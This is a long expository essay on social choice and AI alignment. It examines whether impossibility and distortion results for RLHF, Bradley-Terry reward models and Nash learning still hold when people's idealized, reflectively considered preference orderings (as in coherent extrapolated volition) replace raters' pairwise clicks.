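# Which impossibility results about AI alignment still hold for idealized values

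## From raters' comparisons to idealized orderings

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act on what people want or value. This is hard even when a system serves one person. When it serves many, someone also has to decide how to combine their wishes, because people want different things. Economists and philosophers have studied such problems since the 1950s under the name of social choice theory. The field's best-known results are impossibility theorems, which prove that no method of combining preferences can meet all of a handful of conditions that each look reasonable.

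Between 2023 and 2025, a series of papers applied impossibility results to AI and concluded that no system can align fully with the preferences of many people. The proofs rest on different things: random error in people's answers, too few answers, people who answer strategically, the mathematical form of the trained model, or only the logic of combining rankings. The difference matters when we ask what a system should align with. A click on one of two chatbot answers is a hurried and often badly informed expression of what somebody wants. A long tradition in ethics and a 2004 proposal in AI safety look instead to what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Some of the impossibility results apply only to the clicks, while others would still hold if considered judgements replaced them. Telling them apart requires care about what each proof assumes.

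### How comparisons become a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to teach a language model people's preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) divide it into three steps in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. First, a language model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human raters mark the answer they prefer in each pair. Their recorded choices are the comparison data. Second, developers fit a reward model, a function that gives any output a numerical score, so that its scores match the comparison data as well as possible. Third, they train the language model by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly.

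Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two outputs, the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a three-point lead about 95 percent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes each output as having a hidden strength, which the observed choices reflect with some noise. To build a reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

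In the last step, according to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), developers reward the language model for high scores but subtract a penalty that grows as it drifts from the version they started with. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. It relies on the same formula, which gives each output one number, so it also cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

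The second step merges different people's preferences, because the score r(a) does not depend on who the rater is. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume a single true reward function that everybody's choices reflect up to noise. Every rater's comparisons therefore count as evidence about the same quantity. Suppose a hundred raters compare a with b, and sixty firmly prefer a while forty just as firmly prefer b. The best-fitting lead for a is ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points. The lead would be the same if one rater compared the two a hundred times, could not make up her mind, and picked a sixty times. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile (a list with one ordering for each person) into one collective ranking or choice. Fitting the reward model aggregates preferences without anyone having chosen such a rule, in what Conitzer and colleagues call a "rather intransparent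 or flawed" form.

Real raters disagree a good deal. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI experiment, raters agreed with each other on 72 percent of comparisons between summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives 72.6 percent for raters whom OpenAI had screened for the task. The figures leave open what sort of disagreement this was. If all raters had the same view and each slipped at random on about 17 percent of comparisons, two of them would agree 72 percent of the time. They would also agree 72 percent of the time if nobody ever slipped and every comparison split the raters 83 to 17. The summarization experiment does offer a clue. Agreement among the researchers themselves ran from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to about 80 percent on the easiest, but reached about 95 percent where they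 had talked the comparisons over. So a fair part of the gap was probably oversight that a conversation could repair, at least among colleagues judging summaries. (Colleagues also defer to one another, and few people hold deep convictions about summaries.)

### What people would want if they knew more

A person's idealized ordering is the ranking of outcomes she would have after a specified process of gaining better information and reflecting. The idea has one source in AI safety and one in moral philosophy.

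In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts with a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done as he asked but hasn't helped him, because he wanted the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. This extrapolation can correct more than factual mistakes. In another example, Fred means to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. He actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition,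 since a Fred who had become the man he wants to be would look back on the plan with horror. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists the changes as more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some extra self-control.

Moral philosophers reached a similar idea by asking what makes a life go well. Getting what one wants is not enough, as Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates with a woman desperate to marry a high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. On a full-information account, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she had full information about her options, including what it would be like to live them. Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people fully acquainted with both of two options, and names Sidgwick, Brandt, Harsanyi and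 Rawls among its later supporters. Peter Railton refined it in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser, so that a person's good is what her informed self would want her to want in her actual circumstances. Shemmer (2011) quotes and examines this definition in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. An example from crazy88, who co-wrote a post linking this literature to CEV, shows why the refinement helps. Someone who wants to go to the cinema has good reason to look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look.

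Full-information accounts concern a person's own good, while CEV concerns what she wants for the world, including other people. Defenders of full-information accounts usually exclude some of her informed desires so that a sacrifice she makes with full information still counts as one. CEV's wider notion better suits a decision about what a powerful AI system does to everyone, so an idealized ordering ranks outcomes on whatever grounds the person would have.

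CEV also mixes improving each person's wishes with combining them, two operations that the impossibility theorems keep separate. Yudkowsky has people influence each other as they develop, and he only outlines how their wishes would be combined. He writes that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one of 60 percent, so the rule is not a simple majority vote. Later in the same essay he makes even these rules optional, because he fears they would make it too hard to replace the starting procedure with a better one. A theorem about aggregation, however, needs a definite rule that applies to a profile of separate orderings. A 2010 variant by Tarleton, described in crazy88's post, fits this structure because it extrapolates each individual fully and then has the extrapolated people negotiate a joint utility function.

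Nobody knows how to carry out any of this. *Position* (2026), which argues for a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules for AI, objects that CEV requires a solution to the whole extrapolation problem. That is a serious objection to CEV as an engineering plan. An impossibility theorem would be a deeper objection, because it would mean that even someone who had every idealized ordering could not combine them acceptably. To test whether that is true, we can assume the orderings are available.

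### What the stipulation covers

By stipulation, a person's idealized ordering contains no slips, so she would give the same answer to the same comparison every time. It ranks every pair of outcomes and has no cycles. Somebody computes it from facts about her, as Yudkowsky's scheme would from a readout of her brain, so she is never asked to report it and can't misreport it.

The hardest of these assumptions to accept is that the ordering ranks every pair. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a person's values may be incommensurable, and that a utility function then misrepresents them because it compares everything with everything. Yudkowsky also allows for cases where extrapolation yields no predictable answer, which he calls spread. Circular preferences are a smaller worry. Arbital discusses a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on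 pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and one of its suggestions is to work out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. That sounds like something reflection could resolve, whereas a considered refusal to rank two careers or two kinds of society does not. The assumption is there because the classic theorems take complete orderings as their input, and granting it lets us examine the theorems on their own terms.

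Reflection might or might not bring everyone to the same ordering, and philosophers' reasons for idealizing suggest different answers. Sobel discusses an analogy of David Enoch's, in which people clean a watch and charge its battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If better-informed wishes are better in that way, there is a right answer independent of the wishes, and we would expect some convergence on it. Sobel's own analogy is an ice-cream tasting in which people cleanse their palates between flavours so that each taster knows what she is choosing. Two tasters could do this and still prefer different flavours. Arbital predicts a mixture, in which nearly everyone would object to a machine that turned humanity into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza.

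Knowing more doesn't assign strengths to people's preferences either. A determined tenth of humanity can outweigh a lukewarm majority only if preferences have strengths and a common scale exists for comparing them between people. An ordering provides neither, since it records only that someone prefers a to b and b to c.

A person may have more than one idealized ordering. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible futures of the same Fred would probably write different AIs. Shemmer imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. Drawing on a 1994 paper by Sobel, crazy88's post raises the general worry that a person's outlook shifts over time, each stage yields its own idealized self, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Sobel and Connie Rosati went further and doubted that full information makes sense at all, since a person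 comparing all her possible lives would have to see them from incompatible points of view at once. To resolve the conflicts, crazy88's post suggests a parliament of idealized selves, based on Nick Bostrom's model, who vote and trade with one another. That may work, but the aggregation problem would then arise even for a single person.

An idealized ordering also differs from a perfect data set. Some of the recent theorems assume unlimited comparisons without noise, which idealizes the data but not the person making the comparisons. If Fred were asked a million times which box he wants, and never picked one by accident, he would ask for box A every time. More data corrects the kind of error that the Bradley-Terry model describes, which scatters around a true score and averages out. It does not correct errors that consistently go in one direction, such as the framing effects and loss aversion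 that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out absurd readings of behaviour, such as that people are trying to get what they least want. A theorem that holds for perfect data may therefore still depend on disagreements that better information would remove.

### When a claim transfers

An impossibility theorem remains true when idealized orderings replace comparison data, but a claim based on it can fail, for instance the claim that no AI system can align with many people. Such a claim also assumes that the theorem's premises describe the case and that its axioms, the conditions it places on a good method, are worth requiring. The claim transfers to idealized orderings if both assumptions still hold. It can fail to transfer because a premise becomes false or because the reason for requiring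 an axiom no longer applies.

A profile of 23 people from Conitzer and colleagues will do as an example.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Twelve of the 23 raters prefer A to B, thirteen prefer B to C, and fifteen prefer C to A. No reward model can agree with the majority on every pair, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. This is a small impossibility theorem whose premise is the raters' orderings and whose axiom is agreement with every majority.

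Suppose the orderings came from hurried raters. If one of the four people in the top row learned some fact that made her rank B above A, a majority would then prefer B to A. This would break the circle, and the ranking B, C, A would agree with all three majorities. The premise would be false of the idealized orderings, so the claim would not transfer to them. But reflection might also leave all 23 people's orderings unchanged, or create a circle where there was none before.

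If the circle remains, we can question the axiom that the final ordering must agree with the majority on each pair. One reason for the axiom is practical. A developer who settles pairs one at a time, as the comparisons come in, has only that pair's majority to go by. This reason no longer applies when all 23 orderings are available, because the developer can weigh the majorities against each other and overrule the thinnest, which is A's lead of one person over B. A voting rule called ranked pairs does this and produces the ordering B, C, A. But someone who values majority rule as a matter of equal respect will want it for considered preferences at least as much as for hasty ones, so for her the theorem is as serious a problem as before. Dropping the axiom also doesn't determine a winner. Of the other two voting rules that Conitzer and colleagues try on this profile, one puts C first and the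 other puts A first.

### The question in 2011 and 2019

People were asking whether impossibility theorems apply to idealized preferences well before anyone trained a chatbot on comparison data. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lukeprog (2011) imagined an AI that has extrapolated everybody's values and finds that they do not quite agree. He wanted its utility function to meet four conditions: no single person dictates it; the same choices and preferences always yield the same decision; if every extrapolated person prefers A to B, so does the AI; and adding a new option C does not reverse the group's preference for A over B. He wrote that this is ruled out by Arrow's theorem, which concerns procedures for deriving a collective ordering from individual preferences (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's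 *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives a full treatment), unless preferences are cardinal, meaning that they record by how much A beats B. He thought neuroscience showed that the brain does encode preferences cardinally, and that their natural unit is the action potential per second, the rate at which neurons fire.

The commenters were not convinced. Kaj Sotala suspected that the claim about the brain was an oversimplification. Wei Dai replied that modern economists already work with utility functions in the tradition of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that the trouble lies elsewhere: a whole infinite family of such functions represents each person's preferences equally well, and there is no natural way to combine two families. To use whichever member a brain happens to employ seemed to him "morally indefensible". Another commenter, roystgnr, supplied a case. A person who could rewrite her own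 mind might multiply all her utilities by a hundred. This would change none of her own decisions and would give her far more votes in any collective one. lukeprog answered that he did not know how to solve Wei Dai's problem. (The case of the self-modifier also spoils, a little, the comfortable thought that computing people's preferences leaves them no room for manipulation. It stops them lying about their preferences, though they might still alter them.)

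lukeprog challenged one premise of Arrow's theorem, that a rule has only orderings to work with. His list of conditions omits another premise that idealization might affect. As Conitzer and colleagues state the theorem, the rule must work for every possible profile, including profiles that might never occur among people who had reflected. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, an anonymous 2013 post on the same forum, returned to the subject. The top-scoring reply, by Qiaochu_Yuan, said that John Harsanyi's result on social aggregation seemed more relevant than Arrow's.

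Eckersley (2019) addresses the question in one sentence of *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He writes that Arrow's theorem results from constraints that "may not apply to AI systems". The two he names are the incomparability of different people's preferences and the need for incentive compatibility, which means that people have no reason to misreport. The first is central to Wei Dai's complaint, which was more about comparison between people than about strength of preference. The second is not one of Arrow's conditions, though it is more relevant to other theorems that do have a condition on misreporting.

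Eckersley's main subject was a different family of theorems, about populations of different sizes, and he saw no similar way to avoid those. Gustaf Arrhenius had proved that every complete ranking of possible populations has at least one consequence that strikes people as badly wrong. A single person can hold all the conflicting convictions, so the problem doesn't depend on disagreement between people. Eckersley argued that learning from human choices doesn't remove the conflict, because supervisors who face a series of pairwise choices will reproduce it in their answers. His preferred remedy was to build uncertainty into the objective, for example by letting it leave some pairs unranked. If he is right about these cases, a person who reflected would have to give up some conviction she holds firmly to have an idealized ordering, since such an ordering is stipulated to rank every pair.

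Some AI papers still use Arrow's theorem as a direct argument against any shared goal. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues from it that no logically coherent definition of society's best interest is at once fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. This reading treats all of Arrow's axioms as requirements of fairness or consistency, whether preferences are considered or hasty, and it bars the rule for combining preferences from comparing how much is at stake for different people.

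## Noise in pairwise comparisons

Some impossibility claims that rest on noise no longer hold when idealized orderings, which by stipulation contain no slips, replace comparison data. Others survive, and one well-known result gets worse. The outcomes differ because researchers use the word "noise" for three different things.

A slip is a mistake, as when a rater prefers a but picks b because she is tired or misreads the text. An unrecorded difference is something that leads raters to answer differently but that nobody wrote down, such as their incomes. No rater has made a mistake, but a developer who pools the answers sees only that a won some of the time. The Bradley-Terry model describes strength-dependent randomness. A rater who strongly prefers a to b picks a nearly every time, while one who barely prefers it picks almost at random, so inconsistent answers are evidence of a weak preference.

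Pooled answers rarely show whether raters disagree because of slips, a split into camps, or randomness that depends on the strength of their preferences. The 72 percent agreement in OpenAI's summarization experiment fits the third explanation as well as the other two if all the raters shared one mild preference, with the better summary leading by about 1.6 points.

### What pooled comparisons recover

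*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model. It includes differences in raters' values, circumstances that only the rater knows, instructions that differ between parts of a data set, and passing errors of judgement. In the simplest case of such errors, each answer reflects an option's average utility plus a random error, and the errors are independent and equally spread for every option. Under a mild further condition and with enough data, the fitted scores then rank the options correctly by average utility.

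Differences between people are usually not so evenly spread. For the general case, the paper's main theorem is that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count. If p(a,b) is the share of comparisons with b that a wins (one half when a meets itself), the Borda count in this setting is

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options. The theorem assumes unlimited data and equally frequent pairs. The proof turns on a property of the best-fitting scores. If they implied fewer wins for an option than it actually had, the developer could improve the fit by raising its score. At the best fit, therefore, each option's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, equal its actual wins, and an option with more wins needs a higher score. (A small correction applies when the developer also penalizes large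 scores, but the ranking stays the same.)

If each of the 23 people whose majority preferences form a cycle compares every pair once, A wins 20 comparisons, B wins 24 and C wins 25. The fitted scores are about −0.17, 0.06 and 0.12, so the reward model ranks C first, then B, then A, even though 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that when no set of scores reproduces the observed win rates, fitting finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to them, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. If most of the comparisons had been between B and C, the model fitted to the same 23 people's preferences would have ranked B first.

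The Borda result doesn't depend on mistakes, because these 23 orderings contain none. It would also hold for idealized orderings if somebody split them into pairs and fitted one score to each option, but nobody who has the complete orderings needs to do that. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in each person's ranking, Borda is essentially the only one that a developer can compute from pooled win rates. Someone with complete orderings can use any of the others. Complete orderings also cover every pair, so the result would no longer depend on how often each pair came up.

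Idealization also removes some hidden context. In one experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a data set in which half the labels marked the more helpful of two chatbot answers and half marked the less harmful one. They had another language model relabel part of the data so that the prompt would not reveal which labeling instruction applied. They then tested the models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, where someone had tricked a chatbot into giving the harmful one. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 percent of cases, one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4 percent, and one trained on the mixture in 25.1 percent. A person's idealized ordering already weighs help against harm, so this conflict between instructions would not arise during aggregation.

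When people really disagree, the Borda count can give the wrong ranking even though the majority is right. In an example from the same paper, 60 percent of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option b is worth 3 to 90 percent of people and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everybody. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and for every pair the majority prefers the option with the higher average. Yet the Borda counts are 0.57 for a and 0.60 for b, so the reward model ranks b first. A developer could have found the right answer in the same data by following the majority on each pair, so the error comes from the Borda rule.

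### Two populations that answer alike

No deterministic algorithm can avoid the failure behind the paper's impossibility theorem. Suppose such an algorithm scores every option using unlimited samples for every possible pair, where each sample records which of the two options a randomly drawn rater prefers. For some assignment of utilities to raters, its scores will fail to rank the options by average utility.

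Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, a and b, and two equally common kinds of rater. Everybody values a at 0. In the first population, half the raters value b at 3 and half at −1, so b has an average utility of 1. In the second population, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b's average is −1. Half the raters prefer b in both populations, so the algorithm receives the same data and computes the same scores. It therefore ranks the options wrongly for at least one of the populations.

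In this proof, every rater reliably picks the option she values more. Recording who gave which answer would not reveal how much each person cares, because with only two options, a person's complete ordering is a single comparison. The theorem therefore applies to idealized orderings as well as to clicks, provided that people still disagree after reflection and that average utility is the right objective. The second condition presupposes that one person's utility can be compared with another's.

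Reflection might dissolve some of these disagreements. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on customers' choices learns to leave the information out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the poorer students. A high-income student who learns how the omission hurts others may well come to prefer a chatbot that mentions the grant, if her idealized ordering ranks outcomes on whatever grounds she cares about. If she does not, her ordering would not show how little the extra paragraph bothers her.

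### How much average utility a method can lose

An algorithm that sometimes ranks options wrongly might still do little damage if it errs only where the options' average utilities are close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore measures the size of the loss. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 3 delivers a third of what was possible in the worst case, while a distortion of 1 means that it always does as well as it would with access to everyone's utilities.

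In the model, each person assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1, and people's utilities may differ in any way. The probability that a person with utilities u(x) and u(y) chooses x over y is given by the Bradley-Terry formula, with β(u(x) − u(y)) in place of the difference in scores. The number β is the same for everyone, and a higher β makes choices less random. At β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3 percent of the time, while someone who values x 0.01 more than y picks x 51.2 percent of the time.

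Their lower bound applies to every possible method. If each person supplies only one comparison, then no matter how many people take part, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. This comes to about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10.

The proof again uses people whose answers conceal what they care about. A small minority values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special option at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every option beats every other exactly half the time. If β = 5 and the tiny amount is 0.01, the minority has to be about 2.5 percent of the population. The special option then has an average utility of about 0.0247 and each of the others about 0.0098, a ratio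 of 2.53. But the data look like a series of fair coin tosses, so no method can find the special option except by luck.

The loss comes from the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. When the utility gap is near zero, a small increase in it raises the chance of winning steeply, but the curve flattens as the chance approaches 100 percent. The win rates therefore understate the minority's intense preference relative to the majority's faint one. The bound is exactly the ratio of the slope at zero to the average slope over the whole range. If win rates rose linearly with utility, there would be no loss. This is the case in a simpler model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, which the paper cites. Each person votes for one option, with a probability equal to the utility she assigns it, and with enough voters the vote totals reveal the total utilities.

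When each person supplies two or more comparisons, a sufficiently elaborate method might identify the special option from patterns within each person's answers. The bound then holds only for methods that rarely choose an option that loses to every other option by majority. These include RLHF and most voting rules that theorists recommend.

### RLHF and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use scores. It sets up a game in which two players each propose a distribution over outputs, and the player whose outputs raters prefer more often wins. At equilibrium, no rival distribution beats the chosen one on average. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

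When developers don't limit how far the trained model can move from its starting version, RLHF selects the option with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is at most the square of the general lower bound (about 6.4 at β = 5), and for large β it is at least about β, or twice the lower bound. Nash learning matches the lower bound exactly. It still does so when developers require the model to stay close to its starting version, if we compare it with the best policy that obeys the same limit. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, people pick their least preferred option over their favourite 1 percent of the time, which gives a β of about 4.6 and a guaranteed distortion of about 2.34.

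RLHF does much worse under such a limit, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the paper's example, a large majority loves option c, mildly likes a and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority cares only for b. Nearly all the comparisons are between c and either a or b. The majority picks c over a almost as often as it picks c over b, so these comparisons barely reflect its mild preference for a over b. The minority's support for b has a larger effect, and b ends up with a higher score than a. The starting model almost never produces c and the limit prevents training from changing that, so training can only shift the model between a and b. It shifts the model toward b, which hardly anybody wants. If the two options in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded whatever the value of β. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the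 options that raters compared and those that the starting model tends to produce, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match.

These results about RLHF concern a training procedure and how its data were collected. They don't apply to someone who has complete idealized orderings, because that person can check directly how each individual ranks a against b. The lower bound for all methods is different because it depends on β, which idealization changes.

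### Removing the noise makes it worse

A person with an idealized ordering gives the same answer every time, which corresponds to letting β grow without limit. The lower bound then grows without limit too. Noise can hide people's preferences, but in this model it also carries cardinal information, which is lost when answers are perfectly consistent.

Suppose 51 percent of people value option a at 0.01 and option b at 0, while the other 49 percent value b at 1 and a at 0. The average utility of a is 0.0051 and that of b is 0.49, about 96 times as much. If everyone always picks the option they prefer, a wins 51 percent of comparisons. With Bradley-Terry noise at β = 5, the supporters of b still pick b almost every time, but the supporters of a choose almost at random because they barely prefer it. Option a then wins only about 26 percent of comparisons, and any sensible method picks b. The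 table shows how the example changes with β, next to the general lower bound.

| β | Lower bound on distortion | How often a's supporters pick a | a's share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 50.2% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 52.5% | 26.8% |
| 100 | 50 | 73.1% | 37.3% |
| 400 | 200 | 98.2% | 50.1% |
| no noise | no finite limit | 100% | 51.0% |

The wrong option comes out ahead only when β exceeds about 391. At that value, even the lukewarm supporters of a identify their own preference correctly 98% of the time.

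Option b wins because the error rate depends on what is at stake. A constant error rate would narrow the majority's lead but never reverse it. If everyone picked the wrong option 17 percent of the time, regardless of how much they cared, option a would still win about 50.7 percent of comparisons.

At very low β the distortion approaches 1, so people who answer almost at random would in principle reveal their average utilities almost perfectly. But each answer then carries very little information, and the sampling error in the guarantee for Nash learning grows in proportion to 1/β. The method also depends heavily on the model being right. A rater may waver because two options are hard to compare, not because she is indifferent between them. And since β is the same for everybody, a careful rater looks like one with strong feelings, which amounts to an assumption about how to compare utilities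 between people.

Strictly speaking, the theorem of Gölz and colleagues doesn't transfer to idealized orderings, because it assumes random choices, but an older result does apply. When a rule receives complete, noiseless rankings of m options, its distortion is at least of order √m, even if the rule may use a lottery and each person's utilities are normalized, for instance to add up to 1. Gölz and colleagues cite this result from Boutilier, Ebadian and their co-authors. Rules that may not use a lottery have a distortion of order m², and the Borda count's is infinite.

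A small example shows where the square root comes from. There are 100 options and ten equally large factions, each with a different favourite. Whatever lottery a rule uses, at least one of the ten favourites gets no more than a 10 percent chance. Suppose the faction behind that favourite gives it a utility of 1 and cares about nothing else, while everybody else is almost indifferent and gives each option about 0.01. That favourite then has an average utility of about 0.109, and every other option has about 0.009. The rule's average utility is at most 0.019, so the best option is nearly six times better than the rule's result. With 10,000 options and a hundred factions, the ratio is about 50. Knowing everybody's complete ranking doesn't help, because the rankings would be the same if a different faction were the one that cared.

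With Bradley-Terry noise, the guarantee for Nash learning depends on β, not on the number of options. Without noise, the unavoidable loss grows with the number of options, and a list of possible futures for the world would be far longer than a list of candidate responses to a prompt. Idealization therefore makes this result stronger. The result still assumes that people disagree after reflection and that the goal is average utility. But someone who accepts both assumptions can't reply that more accurate comparisons would solve the problem, since the comparisons in these examples are already perfect.

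### When orderings are enough

Later papers identify conditions under which comparisons do reveal average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) first examines whose preferences an ordinary reward model discounts. When the differences between options follow a normal distribution, fitting the model produces a weighted average of people's utilities, in which each person's weight is the variance of their answers. People who waver therefore get more weight than people who are sure. The paper's formula implies that if everyone's preferences grow stronger in proportion, each person's weight shrinks in inverse proportion to their strength of feeling, so in the limit where nobody hesitates, everyone counts equally however much they care.

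They also give an example where randomness does not help. Seventy percent of people prefer one option by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and thirty percent prefer the other by M points. Once M is at least 3, the minority's option has the higher average utility, but the fitted model favours the majority's option, however large M becomes. With a lead of one point, the majority picks its option 73 percent of the time. In the 51/49 example at β = 5, the noise outweighed the majority's lead only because that lead was so small, a twentieth of a point.

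Aouad and colleagues assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that deviations above it are as common as equally large deviations below it. Under this assumption, the majority in each comparison favours the option with the higher average utility. Their sign estimator fits scores to match as many recorded choices as possible, and so follows the majorities. In a simulation with personas modelled on real people, its results differed from the population's average preferences on 8 percent of comparisons, against 12 percent for the standard method.

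Symmetry still helps without noise, but it leaves a smaller margin for error. If the gap between two options' utilities is distributed symmetrically around its average, a majority of noiseless voters can't favour the worse option, though the vote can be tied. The 51/49 example is very close to such a tie. If we make the groups equal, the gap between a's utility and b's is 0.505 above its average for half the people and 0.505 below it for the rest. The vote is then 50 to 50, although b's average utility is a hundred times a's, and moving one person in a hundred to a's side is enough to elect a. Symmetry must therefore hold almost exactly to rescue idealized orderings, unless many people have preferences close to the average.

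*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops the assumption that everyone must receive the same output. A chatbot with user accounts has some information about each user, so it can respond differently to members of different groups. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per person and, given enough data, matches the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. In a test using human ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, its average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

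The gain can be large. If half the users want one answer and half want another, any single distribution over the two answers satisfies people half the time on average, but a system that recognizes the two groups can satisfy everyone. This works for coffee and chatbot answers because different people can get different ones. When an AI system decides something for everyone at once, such as how to use a shared resource, all the groups get the same outcome. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the original bound still applies when group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences.

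Another theorem in the paper bounds the loss by how much the members of a group disagree about what is best. Disagreement is measured as the gap between the average utility members would get if each had her own favourite and the average utility they would get from the best single choice for the group. Apart from sampling error, the loss is at most a multiple of this gap. The multiple is about 1.5 at β = 5 and 4 at β = 10, and it grows without limit as the noise disappears, so the bound eventually becomes useless for a divided group. If all the members share a favourite, the gap is zero, and so is the loss at any β. People who would all rank the same outcome first after reflection therefore lose nothing when the noise disappears, because their rankings already identify the outcome with the highest average utility.

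## Too few comparisons, and comparisons of parts

Most of the theorems about noise assume unlimited comparisons, which no developer has. A real data set comes from a few of the people a system will affect and covers a few of the situations it will meet. More data would fix that shortage, but it doesn't help when raters compare the wrong things. Raters usually compare two responses to one prompt, while a developer has to choose between whole models, each of which responds to every prompt. Someone could know which response is better for every prompt and still not know which model is better, even if only one person's preferences mattered.

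### Samples of people and issues

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats alignment as a sampling problem, like that of a jury deciding on behalf of a country. Every person ranks the possible outcomes of every issue. The developer sees a random sample of these rankings, each from one person on one issue, and must choose a collective ranking for every issue, including those missing from the sample. The choice is limited to a set of candidates, because a language model can't produce every combination of answers. More important issues appear more often in the sample, and Qiu takes their importance as given.

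Suppose every issue is a yes-or-no question and the developer picks the candidate that agrees with the most sampled answers. Qiu scores a candidate by the share of people who agree with its answer, averaged over the issues according to their importance. With probability 1 − δ, the developer's pick scores within 2ε of the best candidate, provided that the sample size n satisfies

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,d\left(\log d+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

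where c is a constant. The number d, called the VC dimension, is the largest number of issues on which the candidates between them offer every possible combination of answers. A more flexible model needs a larger sample because it can fit the sample's quirks. For issues with more than two outcomes, Qiu proves a similar bound for rules that score each candidate against each sampled ranking.

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. Likewise, a random poll of a thousand people usually estimates a vote share to within about three percentage points, whether the electorate has a million members or a billion. So a shortage of comparisons is no obstacle in principle. There is no shortage if we have everyone's idealized ordering, and if computing them all takes too much computation, a random sample of people would do nearly as well for most purposes. The exception is when a small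 group has a great deal at stake. A sample of a thousand has about a 37 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population, and Qiu's guarantee concerns average agreement, which such a group barely affects.

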